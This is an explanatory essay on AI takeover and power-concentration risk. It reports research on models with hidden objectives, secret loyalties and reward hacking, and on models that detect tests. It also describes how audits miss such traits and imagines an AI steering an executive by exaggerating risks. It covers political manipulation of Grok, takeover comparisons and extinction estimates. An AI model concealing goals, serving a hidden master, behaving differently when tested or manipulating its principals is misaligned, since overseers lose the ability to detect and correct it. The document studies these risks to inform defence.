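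Agent-5 might never need to turn on the chief executive openly. It could control him by choosing which risks to exaggerate, as Agent-4 did with the committee. He might give orders for the rest of his life without realising that his AI had suggested nearly all of them. This would be an AI takeover with a human figurehead, though even he might describe it as capture.

### What auditors have found

Researchers have shown that models can have hidden behaviours that survive ordinary safety training, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. They have also tested whether such behaviours can be found without knowing what to look for, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

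In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal this. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors in such exercises have different degrees of access, and that examining a model's internal workings can recover hidden objectives. Ordinary customers cannot see those workings.

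Four teams and one model are too few to give a general success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any was right. In one of the behaviours, a secret loyalty, the model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

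The agent succeeded in about a third of its investigations when it could only chat with the models, and in more than half when it also had the most useful extra tool. Tools for examining the inside of the models did worse than the best tools that worked from the outside, and sometimes distracted the agent with false leads.

Audits found favouritism in one set of models, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely found this by chatting alone. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

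Lamerton and Roger tested a secret loyalty more directly. Their models encouraged extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when users already held views that pointed that way. Auditors tried five techniques to find the loyalty. When they did not know whom the model served, they failed in all 3,150 attempts on seven models, even if they knew what kind of situation would bring the loyalty out. However, they repeated many of their questions.

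| Study | What the auditors knew or could use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, one hidden objective | Different degrees of access | 3 of 4 teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | Chat only | 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviours | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Average over all tools | 22.2% |
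| Lamerton and Roger, one loyalty | Did not know whom the model served | 0% of attempts |
| Lamerton and Roger, one loyalty | Knew whom it served | At most 17%, depending on model and technique |

Auditors can improve on a success rate of 17 per cent or less by trying more than once. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would find the loyalty about 65 per cent of the time. Knowing whom to suspect therefore matters a great deal. For a plot like Kastner's, auditors could start with the company's executives and the president. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that loyalty to a specific person gives defenders something to look for, unlike a model's own unknown goals.

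If auditors don't have a short list of possible beneficiaries and situations, the number of conversations they need grows quickly. Testing 100 beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. Testing 10,000 beneficiaries in 1,000 situations would take 200 million.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of the data, and some of the examples it rated most worrying came from the part that taught the loyalty. When that part made up about 3 per cent of the data, the monitor gave its highest rating to three examples, and one of these was from that part. An investigator who followed up all three would have discovered the problem. But an executive who could alter the data might also decide who could inspect it, and other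 research suggests that training data can pass on a hidden trait while looking harmless.

These results come from models much less capable than the frontier systems of 2026. Even the largest model Lamerton and Roger used showed the loyalty in only about 70 per cent of the situations meant to trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues think models like theirs may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. But their auditor was also a fairly small AI model, and a better one might have found more.

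Auditors also find a bias much more often when the model is open about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its bias and how often the auditor found it from the outside. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.) Success rates from models that often mention their biases are therefore an unreliable guide to finding secret loyalties, since anyone who created one would want the model not to mention it.

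Auditing the most advanced models may already be harder. In August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described a version of Claude that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It carried out unauthorised attacks in every simulated replay of recent incidents, but ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Mythos Preview seemed to detect tests even more often than Anthropic's earlier models.

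Outside auditors also depend on what a company lets them see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of three Anthropic models, but not of GPT-5. They found no sabotage by the Anthropic models, but acknowledged that the models could still recognise some of the scenarios as tests. The result is mildly reassuring about sabotage, but it is not evidence about loyalty to a particular person, which the researchers did not look for.

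Governments have good reason to check whether models favour a company or a foreign state. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that American officials have much less reason to check for loyalty to the president they work for, and that the bodies now able to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch. An audit might therefore detect a model loyal to an executive like OpenBrain's but miss one loyal to the president.

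### Changes to public models

The best-documented changes to a public model's political behaviour involve Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok had briefly blocked answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said one employee had changed Grok's instructions without approval, and the company reversed the change. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that in April 2025 Grok stopped naming the two men as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and started answering that this was hard to determine. The newer answer may be more accurate, so a change that helps a company's owner does not by itself prove manipulation.

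In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone had again changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Users of X were the first to notice both this change and the one in February. xAI promised to publish the prompt and prevent unauthorised changes, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

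Access to the prompts made later changes easier to explain. Fortune (2025) reported that when users noticed in July that Grok's answers had moved to the right, a programmer, Lucas Hansen, attributed the shift to new instructions. The same week, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays the company's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. If that is right, a few lines of text were enough to change how a chatbot treated the public, though nobody intended the result.

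When Grok 4 answered contested political questions that month, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first, though it did not do this for harmless questions such as which mango is best. Grok's published instructions did not mention Musk's opinions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely reason for the searches was that the model could identify Musk as the owner of the company that built it. After outsiders reported the searches, xAI instructed Grok to give its own reasoned view (Willison, 2025).

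This case resembles a secret loyalty, although xAI said the behaviour was unintended and nobody may have ordered it. Grok gave one man's opinions special weight, though neither its users nor its published instructions mentioned doing so. The behaviour was fairly easy to discover because people could see what Grok was searching for.

The New York Times later used Grok's old prompts to recreate earlier versions and asked them 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the public version had moved towards conservative positions, sometimes after Musk had complained. A version for businesses, which lacked those prompts, answered more neutrally, which is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the difference.

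Outsiders noticed these changes because they affected questions many people were asking, and the answers could be compared with other models' or with Grok's earlier ones. A loyalty in the model's weights that appeared only in a rare situation, such as a constitutional crisis, might leave no such evidence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* noted that outsiders knew little about Grok's training data or how xAI aligned it, even after the company published its prompts. The known cases are also a biased sample, since they exclude any changes that nobody noticed.

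### Open bias and hidden loyalty

A company can openly give its model a political slant. In 2026 xAI advertised Grok 4.20 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Critics of the slant know about it, and customers can choose another model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with disclosed loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences because their purpose is to avoid scrutiny.

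An AI can also have an undisclosed slant that serves no one in particular. In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American elections. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the version for software developers and required it to choose, whereas the ChatGPT app declined to. The professor in charge replied that simple prompts had later produced similar recommendations in the consumer apps.

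The preferences may come partly from the sources a model reads. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it could not search the web. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of their exchanges with Grok. The study is fairly strong evidence of political bias under pressure, but it does not show that either model was secretly working for a person or party.

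In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry least about tampering that gives a model an ideological bias, because ordinary tests detect it relatively easily. They worry more about a model that misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger, which is already feasible. They worry most about a model that looks for ways to help its secret master in any situation, as Agent-4 does. In June 2026 they judged that current models were not yet intelligent, independent or aware enough of their own circumstances to do this, but that this could change soon.

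Kastner also describes a partly secret loyalty. A model specification might be vague about whose instructions ultimately take priority, and the chief executive could train the model to put his first. Employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel powerless to object. An audit for hidden goals could miss this, because the model would be following its published rules as the company chose to interpret them.

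## Which outcome would be worse, and which is likelier

A company head who secretly took power through his AI might control it, or he might be its figurehead. It isn't obvious which would be worse for everyone else, because that depends on what the ruler or the AI wanted, how many people survived, and how much people not yet born should count.

The table compares four outcomes by four tests. Many of the entries are ranges, because each outcome could take milder or harsher forms.

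| Outcome | Deaths and suffering | Loss of freedom | Could anyone reverse it? | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a few people | Anything from very few deaths to genocide | Nobody outside the group has a say, and private freedoms depend on its goodwill | Perhaps, unless AI goes on enforcing the rulers' wishes after they die | Depends on the rulers' values |
| AI takeover | Anything from very few deaths to everyone's | No human has a say | Probably not, if the AI is far more capable than people | Depends on the AI's values |
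| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly little at first, with shortages later | People keep formal rights that matter less and less | Yes at first, but with more difficulty each year | Perhaps rich, but people do not shape it |
| Extinction | Everyone dies, and human suffering ends | Nobody is left to be free | No | None for humans |

The tests can conflict. Extinction kills the most people but leaves no one to suffer afterward, whereas a tyranny could keep eight billion people alive and make most people miserable for centuries. Gradual disempowerment looks mildest at the start, so people might not resist it until it was too late.

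### Why survival can still be a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper for the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he called one such outcome "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches the highest level of technology, but in a way that is very bad and can't be put right. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with advanced medicine and spacecraft could fit this description.

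In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition covers extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia. A small group might force such a dystopia on everyone else, which would be capture. People might also be stuck in a dystopia that nobody wants because they cannot coordinate to escape it, which is close to gradual disempowerment. Ord also considers a dystopia that most people want because they are mistaken about what is good.

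Both accounts draw on Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years. A tyranny that permanently prevented people from building anything better would destroy much of what Parfit feared losing, even though people would still be alive.

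On this view, whether a regime is an existential catastrophe depends heavily on whether it is permanent. If humanity could last another million years, a brutal regime that fell after 200 years would take up 0.02 per cent of that time, so it might not be an existential catastrophe, however many people it killed, while a milder regime that never fell might be one. Lock-in would also require extraordinary stability, since a regime with only a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century would probably be gone within 7,000 years. No human government has lasted nearly that long, which is why writers on lock-in emphasise AI that could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes.

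Many people reject this way of counting. If the people alive now are what matter, extinction is terrible because all eight billion of them would die, and the loss of the trillions who might have lived later makes it little or no worse. Anyone who holds this view should worry most about whether people alive today survive, and might prefer even a bad human ruler to an AI that was more likely to kill everyone.

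### Davidson's case against human rulers

Tom Davidson, co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, argues instead in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a person who used AI to take over the world might put that power to worse use than an AI that took over for itself. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he is not very confident in its conclusions.

Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average person. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still often gain from behaving badly when nobody is looking. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind. They can also watch an AI's actions much more closely than a society can watch its citizens, and can monitor some of the AI's thinking. Davidson finds today's systems more patient and less selfish than most people, and he expects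 future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

But an average person would not take over the world, and an average AI might not either, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would. This can reverse the result, because the values of future AI are so uncertain. Suppose, using invented scores for how good their values are, that eight in ten AI systems score +5 and the other two score −8, while eight in ten people score +2 and the other two score −4. The average AI scores 2.4 and the average person 0.8. But if only those scoring below −3 would seize power, an AI that did so would score −8 and a person −4.

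Davidson thinks this picture is misleading in one respect, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on whether they respect limits, such as obeying the law and accepting correction. An AI with excellent goals might take over to achieve them sooner. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad goals. In the example, if good and bad AI systems were equally likely to take over, the average AI that did so would still score 2.4.

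He is less forgiving of human usurpers. He expects them to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and points out that people can be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might be indifferent to people but would have no particular wish to hurt them. He also thinks competence matters a great deal. A human ruler who controlled the whole future could make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats from rivals. An AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make them, and a human who followed his AI's advice could avoid them too.

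Davidson may be treating the two kinds of usurper unequally. If an AI could seize power to pursue good goals, so could a person. In the Project Prometheus story, for example, Dr Reeves wanted to stop a war. If many human usurpers were like him, selection would be weaker evidence about their values too, although it would still favour people who were very sure of themselves.

### Alien goals and the wish for company

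The most common objection to Davidson's view is that a powerful AI might care about something people would find worthless. He doubts this, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn. However, an AI can understand kindness well enough to imitate it perfectly without caring about it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always stood at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a goal its trainers did not intend, but one that people could recognise, which gives Davidson's view some support.

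Davidson himself worries that developers increasingly train AI in automated environments, where a program checks whether the AI has finished a task. This rewards persistence and efficiency rather than kindness. An AI with mostly such drives might waste large parts of the future, although he still expects it to create a lot that people would value. The attack on Hugging Face fits this worry better than it fits his picture of considerate AI. It is only one incident, but it happened more than a year after he wrote and involved the kind of system he was worried about.

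A human ruler would probably at least want other humans to exist. People mostly want things from one another, such as love, admiration or obedience, and few would be satisfied with an empty planet. But a ruler who keeps people alive because he enjoys being feared also has a reason to hurt them. A ruler might also need only a few thousand subjects, or come to prefer AI companions that expressed admiration more convincingly. Davidson notes that some people may not mind human extinction in itself.

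Extinction matters especially in the comparison because it rules out recovery. Under a tyranny there is still some chance, however small, that the ruler relents or a successor reforms. AI takeover could therefore be worse overall than human takeover if it was much more likely to kill everyone, even if AI usurpers had better values on average than human ones. Someone who thought AI systems could live worthwhile lives might disagree. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, so it leaves open the possibility that a civilisation of AI systems that replaced humans would preserve much of what matters.

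Extinction might be better than a future in which a ruler keeps vast numbers of people, or AI systems able to feel pain, in permanent misery. Davidson considers such a future more likely under a vindictive human than under an indifferent AI. Even a small chance of it could outweigh the other factors in the comparison.

### Whether a secure ruler might be a mild one

Many dictators imprison critics and murder rivals partly because they fear being overthrown. Davidson argues that a ruler with total security and almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone, so he might behave better once he had won. Being generous would also cost him very little.

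In AI Futures Project's story about a company head who quietly takes over, the world ends up peaceful and prosperous, people benefit from new medicine, and the United States shares some of its gains with other countries. The group stresses that it could have gone much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide. It also thinks that concentrated power would make an excellent future less likely, because such a future would need room for many people's values rather than one man's.

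However, a ruler whom nobody could threaten would lose his reasons for kindness as well as his reasons for cruelty. Oman's government, on one account, built a welfare state because it feared revolt. Without that fear, everything would depend on the ruler's character, and years of unlimited power and flattery might make it worse. His subjects could be comfortable and even free in their private lives, but they would have no way to protect that comfort and freedom if he changed his mind or left power to someone worse.

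### A ranking with invented values

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a ranking depends on a few assumptions. A future in which people share control and use it well scores 100. A future with nothing of value in it scores 0, and extinction counts here as such a future. A future with more suffering than good scores below 0. The scores cover the whole future, so the deaths of people now alive hardly affect them.

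| Outcome | Better version | Worse version | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a few people | Mild and prosperous: 50 (70% likely) | Cruel: −20 (30% likely) | 29 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Comfortable but powerless: 40 (60% likely) | People lose the means to live: 0 (40% likely) | 24 |
| AI takeover | The AI wants things people would value: 50 (20% likely) | It wants something worthless: 0 (80% likely) | 10 |
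| Extinction | None | 0 | 0 |

An outcome's expected value is the sum of each version's value multiplied by its probability. For rule by a few people, this is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−20) = 29. On these numbers, rule by a few people is the least bad outcome, and only extinction is worse than AI takeover.

Whether human or AI takeover is worse depends on the assumed chance that an AI which seized power would want things people value. If that chance rises from 20 to 80 per cent, AI takeover is worth 40 and becomes the least bad outcome. Human and AI takeover are equally bad at 58 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and his critics is about this chance, which nobody can reliably measure.

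Whether human rule is better than extinction depends on a different assumption, the score given to the cruel version. If that score is −200 instead of −20, the expected value of human rule falls to −25, which is worse than extinction. Readers who cannot imagine scoring any society that low will never reach this conclusion, but for those who can, the cruel version outweighs nearly everything else.

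### From a conditional estimate to a total

A government deciding where to spend its effort needs to know how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Many of the published probabilities are conditional. For example, AI Futures Project's guesses of 2 to 20 per cent that a company head becomes dictator assume that AI does not take over first, so the overall probability is each guess multiplied by the chance of avoiding AI takeover.

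Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI takeover is 30 per cent. The chance of avoiding it is then 70 per cent, and the range becomes 1.4 to 14 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of AI takeover, the range would be 0.8 to 8 per cent. The range would be higher if it included small groups as well as single rulers.

The 30 per cent in the first calculation is an assumption, so the calculation does not show that AI takeover is at least twice as likely as a dictator. The two probabilities may also be connected. The AI Futures team thinks that if alignment proved so difficult that governments had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would watch the companies more closely and a company head would find it harder to take over. In that case, the 2 to 20 per cent would also have to change.

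### Estimates of extinction

According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This is his own view rather than Anthropic's, and he has also called the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

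Others have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure assumes that neither happens, so his overall estimate might be lower than Irving's.

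In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near future, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The headline refers to extinction, but people could lose control irreversibly and survive.

In an earlier forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it well under 1 per cent. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, have since asked a panel about a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major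 Risks from AI*, the median expert in May and June 2026 put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at nearly everything by 2030.

### What researchers told AI Impacts

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2023 edition covered 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question concerned the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

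AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, though the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few change their minds. The small rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion moved.

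Researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which makes the median a poor summary of what experts think.

The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. It is hard to know which way this biases the result, because people worried about extinction may be keener to answer a survey about AI's future, but some of the most alarmed researchers work at frontier companies.

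AI Impacts also asked how concerned people were about particular developments over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that between 69 and 72 per cent thought each of three developments deserved substantial or extreme concern: authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, and growing inequality. The figure was 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals and 83 per cent, the highest, for false information.

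More researchers were seriously worried about AI in the hands of authoritarian rulers than about AI with its own goals. Concern depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be, so this does not mean they thought a world dictatorship was more likely than an AI takeover. Authoritarian governments also already use AI to watch their citizens, and someone could be very concerned about this without expecting anything like permanent rule by one man.

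Smaller and later studies also found that concentrated power is a common worry. It was one of the two concerns that the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised most often. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in several rounds in late 2025. They gave power centralisation a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the study's bar for catastrophe was fairly low. According to IDM, it would be met by $100 billion in losses, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded, or by a million deaths or very large damage to democracy or privacy.

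### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Whose estimate | What would happen | By when | On what condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Williams | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Impacts, median | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None | 10% |
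| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Centralised power has catastrophic results | By 2030 | Practical precautions | Over 10% |
| AI Futures Project | A company head becomes dictator | No date | AI does not take over | 2–20% |

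Four of the six rows include 10 per cent, but each refers to a different event. *Existential risk from AI survey results* says most such estimates are not directly comparable, because people define the outcome differently and attach different conditions. For example, Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI covered existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, while Carlsmith's original 5 per cent covered disempowerment by one kind of AI by 2070.

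The period an estimate covers can make a large difference by itself. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent in every decade from 2026 to 2100, the total would be about 54 per cent, compared with the tournament's 3 per cent for roughly the same period. Hubinger might not accept this calculation, since he may think most of the danger lies in the next few years. But it shows that "over 10 per cent" and "3 per cent" are much further apart than they look.

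Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey published in 2026, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Since answers to two similar questions were 56 years apart, answers about disempowerment deserve at least as much caution.

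The phrase "disempowerment of the human species" is especially ambiguous here. If one man ruled everyone else through obedient AI, some respondents might say that humanity had lost its power, and others that a human still had it. The AI Impacts figure may therefore already include part of the risk of dictatorship, so adding a separate estimate of dictatorship could count it twice. The figure may also include gradual disempowerment, and no figure in the table covers that outcome alone.

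Answers also depend on who is asked. When organisers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to a change in the question and AI progress since 2023.

It is safer to compare milder and more extreme versions of the same outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, but several rival governments would remain and voters elsewhere would keep their rights. One person's permanent rule over the whole world would require much more to go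 wrong, so it must be less likely than the many smaller losses of freedom that AI could help cause.

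## Whether protection against one danger increases another

Since nobody knows which outcome is most likely, the most useful safeguards would reduce several dangers at once. Some do, but others reduce one danger while increasing another. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrated power could help in some ways. A sole developer would not have to rush to beat competitors, and terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous AI if only one organisation had it.

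| Proposal | Capture | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover | Misuse by many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | More likely, unless outsiders can check it | Little change, or worse | Less likely if it ends a race | Less likely |
| Enforced slowdown or halt | Depends on who enforces it and who is exempt | More time to respond | Less likely while it lasts | Slower to grow, but existing copies remain |
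| Open release | Less likely | Unclear | Probably more likely, since nobody can recall a model | More likely |
| Access for several trusted institutions | Less likely | Little change | Somewhat less likely, since more people can find faults | Slightly more likely with each new holder |
| Independent audits | Less likely if the auditors are really independent | Little change | Less likely | Somewhat less likely |

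These entries are judgements, since nobody has tried most of the proposals with highly capable AI. None of the five does much about gradual disempowerment, which comes mostly from lawful decisions to use AI that works well. An auditor would have no reason to object to such decisions, and thorough testing might encourage more of them. A national project could make matters worse, because a government that sold AI services itself would have an income that didn't depend on its citizens' wages, much as an oil state does.

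### A single national project

In a national project, a government would merge its country's frontier developers or take over their work. The best argument for a national project is that competition makes developers less careful than they would like to be. Davidson and colleagues, who are mostly against the idea, accept that a single project could reduce racing and invest more in safety. It could also better protect its model weights from foreign spies and AI systems that tried to copy themselves out.

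Another argument for government control of advanced AI is that voters can remove a president, while Meta's other shareholders cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg. It seems odd to let whoever happens to run a company make a decision that could endanger everyone.

The main argument against a national project is that anyone who captured it would have no serious rival. As in the Project Prometheus story, outsiders would lack AI good enough to check its models, and the army would depend on a single supplier. If the project's models were secretly loyal to someone, the systems it used to check them might share that loyalty. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers.

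Past national projects needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. An AI project that automated its own research might need only a few.

A national project might not end the race either. American companies would stop competing with one another, but China would still compete with the United States and might see the merger as preparation for conflict. 80,000 Hours warns that concentrating power could make leaders more willing to take risks, because they would have more to lose by coming second.

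Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. A government worried about stolen weights, for example, would have to explain why strict security rules for several companies would not give similar protection.

If a government centralised AI development in one project anyway, they would want it to build in checks from the start. They prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. Its rules would ban using the AI for personal or party advantage and limit how many decisions any one official could make alone.

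They also suggest agreements between countries, like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against others without each other's consent. Such checks would reduce the speed and secrecy that made the project attractive. An ally with real access to the models would also give spies another place to steal them from.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

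A government could instead leave development to several companies and limit how fast all of them moved. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate in future, not for anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem they hoped to solve, which is that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors.

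By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development around the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

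He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
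- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposed both coordination with China and continued restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk endorsed the proposal, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would give society more time to prepare for the effects of public models. But it could make capture more likely than no slowdown would, because company insiders would keep getting better AI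 while everyone else's stayed the same.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and observe a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that, for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait and set capability thresholds that models could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

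The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast research would otherwise go. Suppose automated research could produce a new generation of models every 30 days, so that four generations would take 120 days. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each of the first three generations to build the next, the same progress would take 390 days. This assumes they made no progress during the waits, although they could continue research with older models. Such a delay could help against capture as well as takeover, because the first company to automate its research would have less chance to turn a lead of weeks into a lead of years.

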